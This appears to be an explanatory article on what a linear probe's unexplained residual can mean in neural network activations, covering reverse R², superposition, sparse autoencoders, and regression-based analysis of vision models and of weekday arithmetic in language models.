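# What lies in the unexplained residual of a linear probe

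## What a linear probe is and four things its residual can mean

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to the numbers a neural network computes internally, in order to predict a property of the network's input, such as a word's part of speech, a city's latitude, or whether a statement is true. When the probe predicts well on new inputs, a weighted sum of those internal numbers is enough to recover the property. This alone doesn't explain how the network represents the property. The property is often a single number per input, while the network's state for the same input may be a list of several thousand numbers, and predicting the one number perfectly constrains the rest of the list very little.

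### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The list at one layer for one input position is called an activation, written x. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation for each token at each layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so we can describe directions in that space and the shape that many activations form together.

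Most language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes the state after any layer as the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all components up to that point. This running total is called the residual stream because each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025).

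The phrase "the residual of a probe on the residual stream" uses "residual" in two unrelated senses. In statistics, a residual is what remains after subtracting a prediction from an observation. The residual stream, where researchers most often fit probes, is the whole activation rather than something left over.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes separately from the network so that measuring it did not change it.

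To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs for which the value of the target, z, is known, runs the network on them, and stores the activations at one layer. For a numerical target, least squares then finds the weights w and the intercept c that bring

ẑ = w·x + c

as close to z as possible. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability. There is a cruder recipe too. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether a language model's activations distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, takes the average activation over passing attempts, subtracts the average over failing attempts, and uses the difference as the direction.

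A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so it should be scored on examples it wasn't fit on. The follow-up experiments in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* divide the data into five folds, fit on four and score on the fifth, and keep all attempts at one problem in the same fold. Without that grouping, a probe could score higher because its training data included other attempts at the same problem. The study also picks its best layer using the same scores it reports, with no further held-out set, which probably inflates the result a little.

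Three scores recur. For a numerical target the usual one is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − (average of (z − ẑ)²) / (variance of z).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. For categories, accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It can mislead when one category is rare, since a probe that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate if 95% of the true answers are "no". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it as the probability that a positive example gets a higher probe score than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

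Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a figure such as 87.8 means little without something to compare it with, because it depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the network. For comparison, Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on a standard set of handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov also describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised for word-level properties. They gave the words random labels, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracted its score from the real one, because whatever the probe achieves on random labels is memorisation.

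A probe's score also doesn't measure how much information a layer contains. Later layers of a feed-forward image network are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The error fell because the answer became easier to read with a weighted sum.

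### Why anyone expects a straight line to work

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, with the activation's length along that direction giving the concept's strength. In the strong version, an activation is well approximated by a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and list a fair number of counterexamples.

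*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates two claims that are often grouped together as the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that every representation lies along a line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of a few representations out of many. The paper disputes only the first. If a concept occupies a plane or a curve, a probe with a single direction leaves part of that concept in the residual, along with everything else the activation contains.

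Even so, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an engineering reason to expect directions. A typical layer is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature (a property that the network represents) in a single step.

The same paper gives the standard account of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active often, the networks kept two and dropped three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. This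 arrangement causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The idea that large language models do the same is widely held but still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

Because of interference, a linear probe can score poorly on a feature even when the representation holds almost all the information about it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the smallest possible case. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear probe that takes a positive h to mean f₁ is active and a negative h to mean f₂ is active errs only when both are active. Its R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p is 0.05. The best linear probe has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare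 the features are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network used to find feature directions from activations alone, without the labelled target a probe needs. It takes an activation x and computes a strength for each direction in a large learned dictionary, setting most of the strengths to zero. It then multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, SAE(x). The SAE is trained to reconstruct x closely while limiting the number of directions in use.

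### Four leftovers

What a probe or an SAE "leaves unexplained" can mean any of four quantities, which have different formulas and generally different values.

| Leftover | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Target error | z − ẑ | How far off is the probe's prediction of the property? |
| Complement | x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w | What does the activation contain outside the probe's direction? |
| Activation residual | x − (m + a z) | Which part of the activation can no linear function of the target predict? |
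| SAE error | x − SAE(x) | Which part of the activation is missing from the SAE's reconstruction? |

The target error is one number per input, and R² summarizes only this error. The error need not be noise. In the two-feature case above, the best linear probe for f₁ predicts p + h/2, so its error is (f₁ + f₂)/2 − p, which is half the number of active features minus a constant.

The complement is the vector left after subtracting from the activation its component along w, which leaves d − 1 of the d dimensions unchanged. Barez and colleagues give the formula in their account of amnesic probing, which tests whether a network's behaviour changes when researchers delete a probe's direction while the network is running.

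The activation residual comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activation x from the target z. Least squares finds a vector a, with one slope for each coordinate of x, and a constant vector m; the residual is x − (m + a z). *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) defines a linear representation using this split and requires the residual to be small. The regression can also include several variables. Engels, Michaud and colleagues regress activations on several known functions of the input at once, then inspect the residual for whatever they have yet to explain. The residual is uncorrelated with the variables in the regression by construction, but it can still depend on them nonlinearly.

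The SAE error involves no target. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for the variance in activations that SAEs fail to explain, and shows that part of this variance is linearly predictable from the activation itself.

### An example with three coordinates

All of this fits into an activation of three numbers. Let the target z be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, let b be a hidden flag that equals +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of z, and let the activation be

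x = (z, 3(z² − 1/3), b).

The best linear probe puts a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the other two. Its prediction equals z for every input, so the target error is always zero and R² is 1, which by the usual standard leaves nothing to explain.

A uniform variable on [−1, 1] has variance 1/3. The average of z⁴ is 1/5 and the average of z² is 1/3, so z² has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. Multiplying z² by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, which gives 0.8. The flag has variance 1, so the three variances add up to about 2.13. The coordinate that the probe reads accounts for about 16% of this total, a share called reverse R².

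Projecting out the probe's direction leaves the complement (0, 3z² − 1, b). Plotted against z, the second coordinate is a parabola that equals 2 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle. Its correlation with z is zero because the contributions from the left and right halves cancel, yet z determines it completely. The part of the activations that depends on the target therefore lies on a curve that spans two dimensions, and the probe has found one of them. The third coordinate, b, is either +1 or −1, so the complement splits into two clusters, and knowing z doesn't help predict which cluster a point belongs to. Of the complement's 1.8 units of variance, 0.8 comes from the target and the other 1 comes from b, which is unrelated to it.

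This kind of curvature appears without anyone designing it. Kutluozen and colleagues drew pairs of numbers uniformly from a square and fed them through a fixed random transformation into an untrained network. Linear probes recovered both numbers. When they plotted the activations against the two recovered numbers and the largest leftover direction, the points from the flat square formed a saddle.

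In the three-coordinate example, the activation residual equals the complement, (0, 3z² − 1, b), only because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the third coordinate were b + z, the best probe would still use only the first coordinate and still be perfect. The activation residual would not change, since regression on z removes the linear contribution of z from every coordinate. But the complement would become (0, 3z² − 1, b + z), and a new linear probe on it would predict z with an R² of 0.25, so deleting a probe's direction can leave other copies of the information in place.

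The SAE error depends on the dictionary. In the original example, suppose an SAE has four directions, two opposite ones along the first axis and two along the third, because strengths cannot be negative. It rebuilds z and b exactly, with at most two directions active at a time, and its error is (0, 3z² − 1, 0), or 37.5% of the variance. The SAE error contains none of the flag, which makes up more than half of the complement's variance.

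Even the complement can hide structure, as one more change to the data shows. If we delete every point with |z| below 0.2, a fifth of the total, the first coordinate still equals z, so the probe's predictions remain exact and R² remains 1. In the full space, each parabola loses its bottom and splits into two arcs, which makes four separate pieces where there were two. In the complement, the two arcs of each parabola overlap because z and −z have the same height, and the only trace of the deletion is that the lowest values, between −1 and −0.88, are missing. The gap lies along the probe's direction, so finding it requires looking at the distribution of the predictions, for instance in a histogram, because no average of their errors will reveal it.

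Finally, the third coordinate could be Gaussian noise with variance 1 instead of a flag. The variances above, the probe, its R² and the 16% would all stay the same, and only the shape of the leftover would change, from two clusters to one. Even with a real flag, the activations at this layer don't show whether the network uses it. Two networks could have identical activations here while the later layers read only z in one and only b in the other, and every probe would score the same on both. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, with "some decoder can recover this" near the bottom and "changing this changes the behaviour, by the route claimed" near the top. A probe score alone belongs near the bottom. So for any leftover in a real network, we have to ask whether it is noise or structure and, if it is structure, whether the network uses it.

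## How a near-perfect probe can account for little of the activation

In the three-coordinate example, the probe was perfect, but the coordinate it read accounted for only 16% of the activation's variance. In October 2026 Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether trained vision models show a similar gap. They gave a mathematical reason to expect a good probe score from almost any network with enough units, trained or untrained, and then measured how well the target predicts the activation. In the model they studied most closely, a probe predicted the positions of objects in an image with an R² of 0.88, but those positions predicted only 18% of the variance in the activations.

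### Why a random network can pass the test

In an untrained network with random weights, each unit computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of these functions, but with enough different functions, those sums can approximate almost any smooth target.

To see why, write ψ(u; ω) for the value of one unit on input u, where ω stands for the unit's random weights. Suppose that the target is a weighted average over all the units that could have been drawn:

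z(u) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ(u; ω).

This is the sense in which the target has to be smooth. A target that is hard to build from units of this kind needs large values of β, and some targets can't be built at all. Now draw d units at random and give unit i the probe weight β(ωᵢ)/d. The prediction is an average of d independent terms, each with mean z(u), so its error shrinks as d grows. If no unit's output exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. With r targets the errors add up to at most rK²B²/d. It follows that a probe with mean squared error below ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

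d ≥ rK²B² / (εδ).

This comes to 2,000 units for one target with K = B = 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The argument does not involve training.

Easy targets need far fewer units than the bound suggests. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. One task was to report the value of a particular input, and a linear readout could do this with at least 98% accuracy before any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a sentiment probe reached nontrivial accuracy on 300 film-review sentences using activations from a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. According to the paper, that case is easy to catch, and the greater worry is results that are far above chance but not far above those from the same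 analysis of a randomised network.

### The linear world model and the kernel machine

A high probe score therefore fits two very different pictures of a network. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first a linear world model. Let z̃ be the list of targets, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A network has a linear world model of them, with residual level σ², if its activations satisfy

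x = W z̃ + μ + ε,

where μ is a constant, ε is uncorrelated with z̃, and the average of ‖ε‖² is at most σ² times the sum of the squared entries of W. That sum is the variance the targets contribute to the activations, so σ² caps the residual variance as a multiple of it. When σ² is 0, the activations are an exact flat image of the targets, and a square of target values becomes a flat parallelogram in activation space. The name promises more than the definition, which concerns only a chosen list of targets and how much of the variance they explain linearly.

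In the second picture, the network resembles a kernel machine, which predicts with weighted sums of a very large set of nonlinear features. The target is one of many outputs such sums can produce. Suppose the first r coordinates of an activation are uncorrelated targets, each with variance 1, and the other M coordinates each have variance s² and are uncorrelated with the targets. A probe can read the targets perfectly from the first r coordinates, but those coordinates account for only r/(r + s²M) of the variance. With two targets and 1,000 other coordinates of variance 1, the share is 0.2%.

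### Reverse R² and its ceiling

Reverse R² measures that share. For a single target, write x = m + a z + e, where e is the activation residual. Since e is uncorrelated with z, the variances of the two parts add. Summed over all coordinates, the total variance of the activation is ‖a‖² Var(z) + V, where V is the total variance of e, and

reverse R² = ‖a‖² Var(z) / (‖a‖² Var(z) + V).

With several targets, the numerator is the summed variance of the linear prediction from all of them. The formula does not include the probe's own score. V can grow without limit while forward R² stays at 1, as long as some direction still carries the target without noise. For the three-coordinate example, the formula gives 0.156, which is the 16% from before.

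The measure comes from neuroscience. Researchers had judged image-recognition networks as models of the brain by how well the networks' units predict recorded neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) instead predicted the units from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Networks that explained about half of the neurons' variance often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's gave similar results in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar argue that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

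For some networks, a reverse R² of 0.2 is close to the maximum. With one target, the predictions m + a z lie on a line. Because the residual is uncorrelated with the predictions, the activations vary along that line at least as much as the predictions do. The activations vary most along the first principal component, so reverse R² for one target can't exceed that component's share of the variance. For r linearly independent targets, the predictions lie in a space of at most r dimensions, and the limit is the combined share of the top r principal components.

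In the three-coordinate example, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the coordinate axes. The hidden flag is the first component, with variance 1 out of a total of 2.13, so any single number can linearly explain at most 0.469 of the variance. The target explains 0.156, a third of that maximum.

An experiment on image networks shows why the ceiling is needed. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) added a training penalty that concentrated a network's variance in fewer directions. In the group with the most concentrated variance, the share of the network's variance that macaque neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%, while prediction of the neurons got modestly worse. A comparison of raw reverse R² between two networks therefore depends partly on how spread out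 their variance is.

### Two further checks

The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures how closely the targets line up with the leading principal components, regardless of how much variance those components carry. The procedure keeps the top r components, rescales each to variance 1, and computes reverse R². The score is the fraction of each component's variance that the targets explain linearly, averaged over the r components. In the example, r is 1 and the leading component is the flag, which is unrelated to the target, so spectral concentration is zero.

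The remaining check is transfer, which means fitting the probe in one condition, such as images in one visual style, and testing it in another where the same targets apply. A probe that relies on incidental features of the first style should fail in the second.

Kutluozen and colleagues treat all three as necessary conditions. A low score counts against a linear world model of the chosen targets, but high scores don't prove that the network has one.

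### What training does in a simulation

The researchers tested the diagnostics in the simulation that produced the saddle described earlier. In this simulation, each pair of numbers is converted into 256 cosine values, which a two-layer network turns into activations. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the original pair through a linear readout.

Untrained networks reached a forward R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100 units, so the probe score no longer separated them from trained networks. At 1,024 units, reverse R² levelled off near 0.2 for untrained networks, compared with 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step. Networks trained without weight decay also had a perfect forward R², but their reverse R² was only 0.78. A likely reason is that weight decay penalizes the large readout weights needed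 to read a target from a low-variance direction, so training moves the target onto directions where the activations vary a lot.

The networks in this simulation receive no information beyond the two targets, so every activation is a function of those targets. The unexplained 80% in the untrained networks is therefore entirely curvature. Reverse R² alone could not establish this, because unrelated properties of the input would also lower it.

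The simulation also shows how the ceiling can mislead. The top two principal components of the untrained network carry about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² near 0.2 is roughly four fifths of the attainable maximum, which looks respectable. Spectral concentration is also fairly high at this width, at 0.71. Interpreting the result requires both the raw score and its ratio to the ceiling, and Kutluozen and colleagues report both.

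### What the diagnostics found in pretrained vision models

The experiments on real models use SVG-World, a purpose-built set of computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Each figure has a horizontal position and a depth, which makes 12 targets. The same layouts appear in two styles, an underwater one called AquaWorld and a western one called WestWorld, with 10,000 images each. The main model tested is DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images that represents each image as a vector of 768 numbers.

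Linear probes on that vector predicted the positions with an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy of the network. Part of the gap came from the probes' fixed penalty on large weights, which hurts the untrained network more because its activations vary much less. With a tuned penalty, the untrained network reached 0.66. Random features at this width can therefore predict the positions fairly well, though not as well as trained features. The untrained network did worst on the animals, which are small.

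In the reverse direction, the 12 positions predicted 18% of the trained network's variance and 2% of the untrained network's. In AquaWorld, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.212 and its ceiling was 0.609, so the positions explained 35% of the attainable variance, compared with 5% before training. Spectral concentration rose from 0.03 to 0.26. Training had moved the representation of the positions towards the network's leading directions, but most of the trained network's variance was still not linear in the positions.

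Probes decoded the positions better from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance in those models' activations. From the small model to the large one, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

Transfer between the styles was partial. When the image was summarized instead by the average over its patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues call the persistence of this gap between trained and untrained networks their strongest signal, but its size varies a lot between models. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the cross-style correlation was 0.34 after training and 0.31 before. Even DINOv3's predictions needed rescaling for the new style, and the R² after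 rescaling was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

The comparison becomes ambiguous on three older benchmarks (dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D), which show a single object against a plain background. The table gives scores for the trained DINOv3-B/16, untrained copies, and the raw pixels of the same images shrunk to 32 by 32. Its SVG-World row averages the two styles and uses tuned penalties, so the numbers differ slightly from those above.

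| Images | Forward R² (trained / untrained / pixels) | Reverse R² (trained / untrained / pixels) | Share of ceiling (trained / untrained / pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 / 0.995 | 0.19 / 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.04 / 0.42 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 / 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.74 / 0.44 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.998 | 0.11 / 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.72 / 0.94 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.19 / 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.58 |

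On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the untrained network has a much higher reverse R² than the trained one. When an image contains one object, the object's position, size and colour cause most of the variation in the pixels, and an untrained network whose activations stay close to its input can preserve that variation. A high reverse R² in such a case is not evidence of learning.

The pixel scores also weaken the main result. On SVG-World, a linear probe reads the positions better from raw pixels than from DINOv3, and the positions account for a larger share of the pixels' ceiling than of DINOv3's. DINOv3 does much better than an untrained network, but its only advantage over the pixels in these scores is a slightly higher raw reverse R².

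The encoding of the targets can also change which network has the higher reverse R². On 3D Shapes, the untrained network's reverse R² is 0.56 higher than the trained network's when the regression encodes cyclic properties as a sine and a cosine and omits categorical ones. When every property is encoded as a plain index, the trained network's is 0.08 higher. In four of the six transformer-benchmark pairs, the same network, trained or untrained, scored higher under all three encodings the researchers tried.

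Results on photographs were closer to those on SVG-World. On CelebA, a collection of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the attributes accounted for 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling in pretrained models and 0.07 to 0.11 in untrained ones. Forward R² was only about 0.4 on CelebA, so this is evidence about mediocre probes rather than near-perfect ones.

### How much follows from a low reverse R²

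A low reverse R² means the chosen targets are not the main axes along which activations vary. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues count against concluding from this that the network hardly uses the targets, or that the large remainder must have an important function.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment on networks trained to report two independent properties of the input. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last layer before the output played the same role for each. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5%. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning accounts for part of it.

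The hard property accounted for 5% of the variance but mattered as much to the network as the easy one, which accounted for 50%. When the researchers shifted activations along the hard property's direction, the network's answers about that property flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard property took much smaller shifts than flipping those about the easy one. The share of variance a property accounts for is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses it, whether the property is the probe's target or part of the residual. If a researcher had probed only the easy property, half of what the network computed would have been in a small part of the residual.

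Reverse R² can also be low because a representation is curved, as some are in language models. Without the flag, the activation in the three-coordinate example is (z, 3z² − 1), which depends only on the target. Reverse R² is still only 0.29, because a straight line misses most of the variation along the parabola. Adding z² to the regression as a known variable raises the score to 1. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics give low scores to properties that a network encodes faithfully along a curve, and underweight properties on sparse, low-variance or superposed directions.

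A general-purpose model also benefits from representing much besides any one list of targets. The DINOv3 scores are for 12 positions, but the figures in the images also vary in skin colour and facing direction. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect pretrained models to satisfy their definition, and they treat it as one end of a scale. The decline in reverse R² from small to large DINOv3 models could simply mean that the larger ones represent more.

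Kutluozen and colleagues also make a more practical claim, that structure outside the probe's direction can govern behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Their simulation supports this only weakly. They fitted probes on pairs of numbers near the centre of the square and tested them further out. The networks trained without weight decay had a reverse R² of 0.78, but their probes extrapolated almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Probes on untrained networks extrapolated less well at small and moderate widths and came close only at large ones. The researchers also expect that steering a model along directions from representations that fail the diagnostics will work on familiar inputs and degrade on shifted ones, but they have not tested this. They leave language models to future work as well, and name published probes for board positions and for space and time as candidates.

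### When the representation is linear and the probe still fails

Superposition can produce the opposite error, in which a probe scores poorly on a property that the network represents linearly, as in the earlier example with two features in one number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is the sum of feature directions described earlier, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a probe bᵢ whose output bᵢ·x stays close to zᵢ.

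The output of such a probe is zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus a term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other active feature. In the worst case these extra terms all have the same sign, so with k features active, keeping their total below an error ε requires each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ to be about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly with the square of k. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough for m features and that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that making the activations larger doesn't help a linear decoder, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor.

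In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer has 4,096. These figures are hard to rely on because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, and the theorem behind the linear figure doesn't cover this case. As Garg and colleagues state the theorem, it would apply here only if the error allowance exceeded 2.2. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs zero would meet that allowance, since its error is never more than 1. Shi and colleagues add that the bound concerns uniform accuracy over all sparse inputs, and that average accuracy under a particular distribution can behave differently.

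The experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* are better evidence. In a small version of the test, three concepts are represented in two dimensions, and two are active at a time. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe for concept 1 can then score well by relying partly on concept 2, which no longer works when the test data pair 1 with 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions with 50 to 10,000 synthetic concepts. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which runs a separate optimisation for each activation to find a few directions that add up to it. When given the true directions, sparse coding stayed about 0.97 accurate on new combinations for every number of concepts, so the information was still present in a linear code.

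With directions learned from data, sparse coding scored 0.92 and the linear probe 0.83 for up to 500 concepts. Beyond that, learning the directions became too hard and the probe scored higher. On text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and the probe 95.6%. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established for synthetic data but untested in language models.

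## Subtracting what is known and reading what remains

A low reverse R² means that the chosen variables miss most of an activation, but it doesn't identify what they miss. To find out, researchers can subtract everything the known variables predict and look for a pattern in the activation residual. Engels and colleagues developed this into a procedure they call explanation via regression (EVR) in their work on features that don't lie along a line. They used it to find a circle in a language model's activations that ordinary plots had not shown, and they took the circle as a hint about the model's algorithm. Later experiments on a different model point to a different algorithm.

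### Explanation via regression

A researcher starts with a set of inputs with known properties and chooses a few functions of those properties, g₁ to gₖ. Least squares then splits each activation into

x = m + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ + e.

This is the reverse regression described earlier, but with several functions of the input instead of a single target. Its R² is a reverse R², and e is the activation residual. The researcher inspects e, describes any pattern in it as a new function of the input, adds that function to the list and fits again. The fits take seconds on an ordinary processor, and most of the time goes into interpreting the plots.

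The residual has thousands of coordinates, so inspection begins with principal component analysis (PCA). Plotting the residuals along the top two components can reveal a ring or separate clusters. For inputs with two known properties, Engels and colleagues also draw a residual RGB plot, a grid with one property on each axis. Each cell's red, green and blue values come from the residual's positions along its top three components, so cells with similar residuals have similar colours.

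Stripes in the grid indicate which variable the list still lacks. Suppose the rows are days of the week and the columns are durations in days. A horizontal stripe means the residual depends on the starting day, a vertical stripe means it depends on the duration, and a diagonal stripe means it depends on the day you arrive at. For example, Monday plus three days, Tuesday plus two and Wednesday plus one all give Thursday, and they lie on one diagonal. The Thursday stripe continues at the opposite edge of the grid, from Thursday plus seven down to Sunday plus four.

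The functions can be quite specific. One on the weekday list, labeled "tomorrow", equals 1 when the duration is one day and 0 otherwise.

Engels and colleagues stop once the list explains most of the variance, and conclude that it then covers everything the activations represent. That conclusion is too strong, because the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment was essential to the network's answers but accounted for only about 5% of the layer's variance. A search that stopped at 90% of the variance could easily miss such a property.

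### The answer-day circle in Mistral 7B

The main example uses prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 prompts. Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers, answers 31 of them correctly. Engels and colleagues examined the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In the second half of the layers, the top principal components of these activations showed no obvious circle or line for the answer day.

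They then regressed the layer-25 activations on one-hot codes for the starting day and the duration. A one-hot code has a separate 0-or-1 variable for each possible value, so it assumes nothing about how the values are arranged. Because the 49 prompts form a complete grid, the regression amounts to simple averaging:

e = x − (average for this starting day) − (average for this duration) + (overall average).

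The top two principal components of e formed a clear circle, with the points in order of the answer day. The starting day and the duration had obscured this pattern in the raw activations.

The subtraction can't damage the circle. Each answer day occurs exactly once with every starting day and once with every duration, so anything in the activation that depends only on the answer has the same average along every row and column of the grid. The researchers used the answer day only to colour the points, not in the regression or the PCA, so the regression can't have created the circle by overfitting to the answer.

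That colouring uses the correct answers, though, and Mistral gets 18 of the prompts wrong. In 13 of them it gives the day before the correct one, which would be next to it on the circle. The circle could therefore encode the right answer and later layers could decode it incorrectly, or the angles themselves could be slightly wrong. Colouring the points by the model's own answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

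Engels and colleagues also used EVR to test which components compute the answer. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. For the ten heads with the largest effect on the answer, they compared a regression on starting day and duration with one that also included a one-hot code for the answer day. If a head only carries the inputs, adding the answer day should improve the fit very little.

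Adding the answer code will always explain some more variance, because extra regressors fit chance patterns. With 49 prompts, the first regression uses 13 degrees of freedom and leaves 36. The answer code uses 6 of those, so randomly assigned answer days would explain about a sixth of the remaining variance. The last column below gives this chance gain for six of the Mistral heads.

| Layer and head | R² with starting day and duration | R² with answer day added | Gain | Gain expected by chance |
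|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, head 13 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 18, head 30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 21, head 26 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 22, head 15 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 28, head 18 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 30, head 24 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The gains up to layer 22 are about what random labels would give, and the gains in layers 28 and 30 are several times larger. By then the answer is already present at the last token. Engels and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward blocks compute the answer and that attention heads take no part. The weekday results for Mistral support this conclusion. In the same analysis of months, a head in layer 19 is an exception. Adding the answer month raises its R² from 0.40 to 0.66, compared with a gain of about 0.05 expected by chance.

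### From the circle to an algorithm

A circle of answer days suggests that the model might be doing modular arithmetic, representing the starting day as an angle and rotating it by an amount that depends on the duration. Small networks trained only on modular addition use trigonometric methods like this, and Engels and colleagues suggest that Mistral may too. They did not find a small set of neurons that carries out the rotation.

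In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the algorithm in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours, and gave it plain sums such as "6+8=". They found that for "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for plain sums, and then converts 14 into February.

They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that copying the part of an activation that lies in it from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. If the subspace holds the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. For weekdays, they could swap the starting day or the duration separately with over 98% success just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. After that block, they could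 no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the answer with 98% success.

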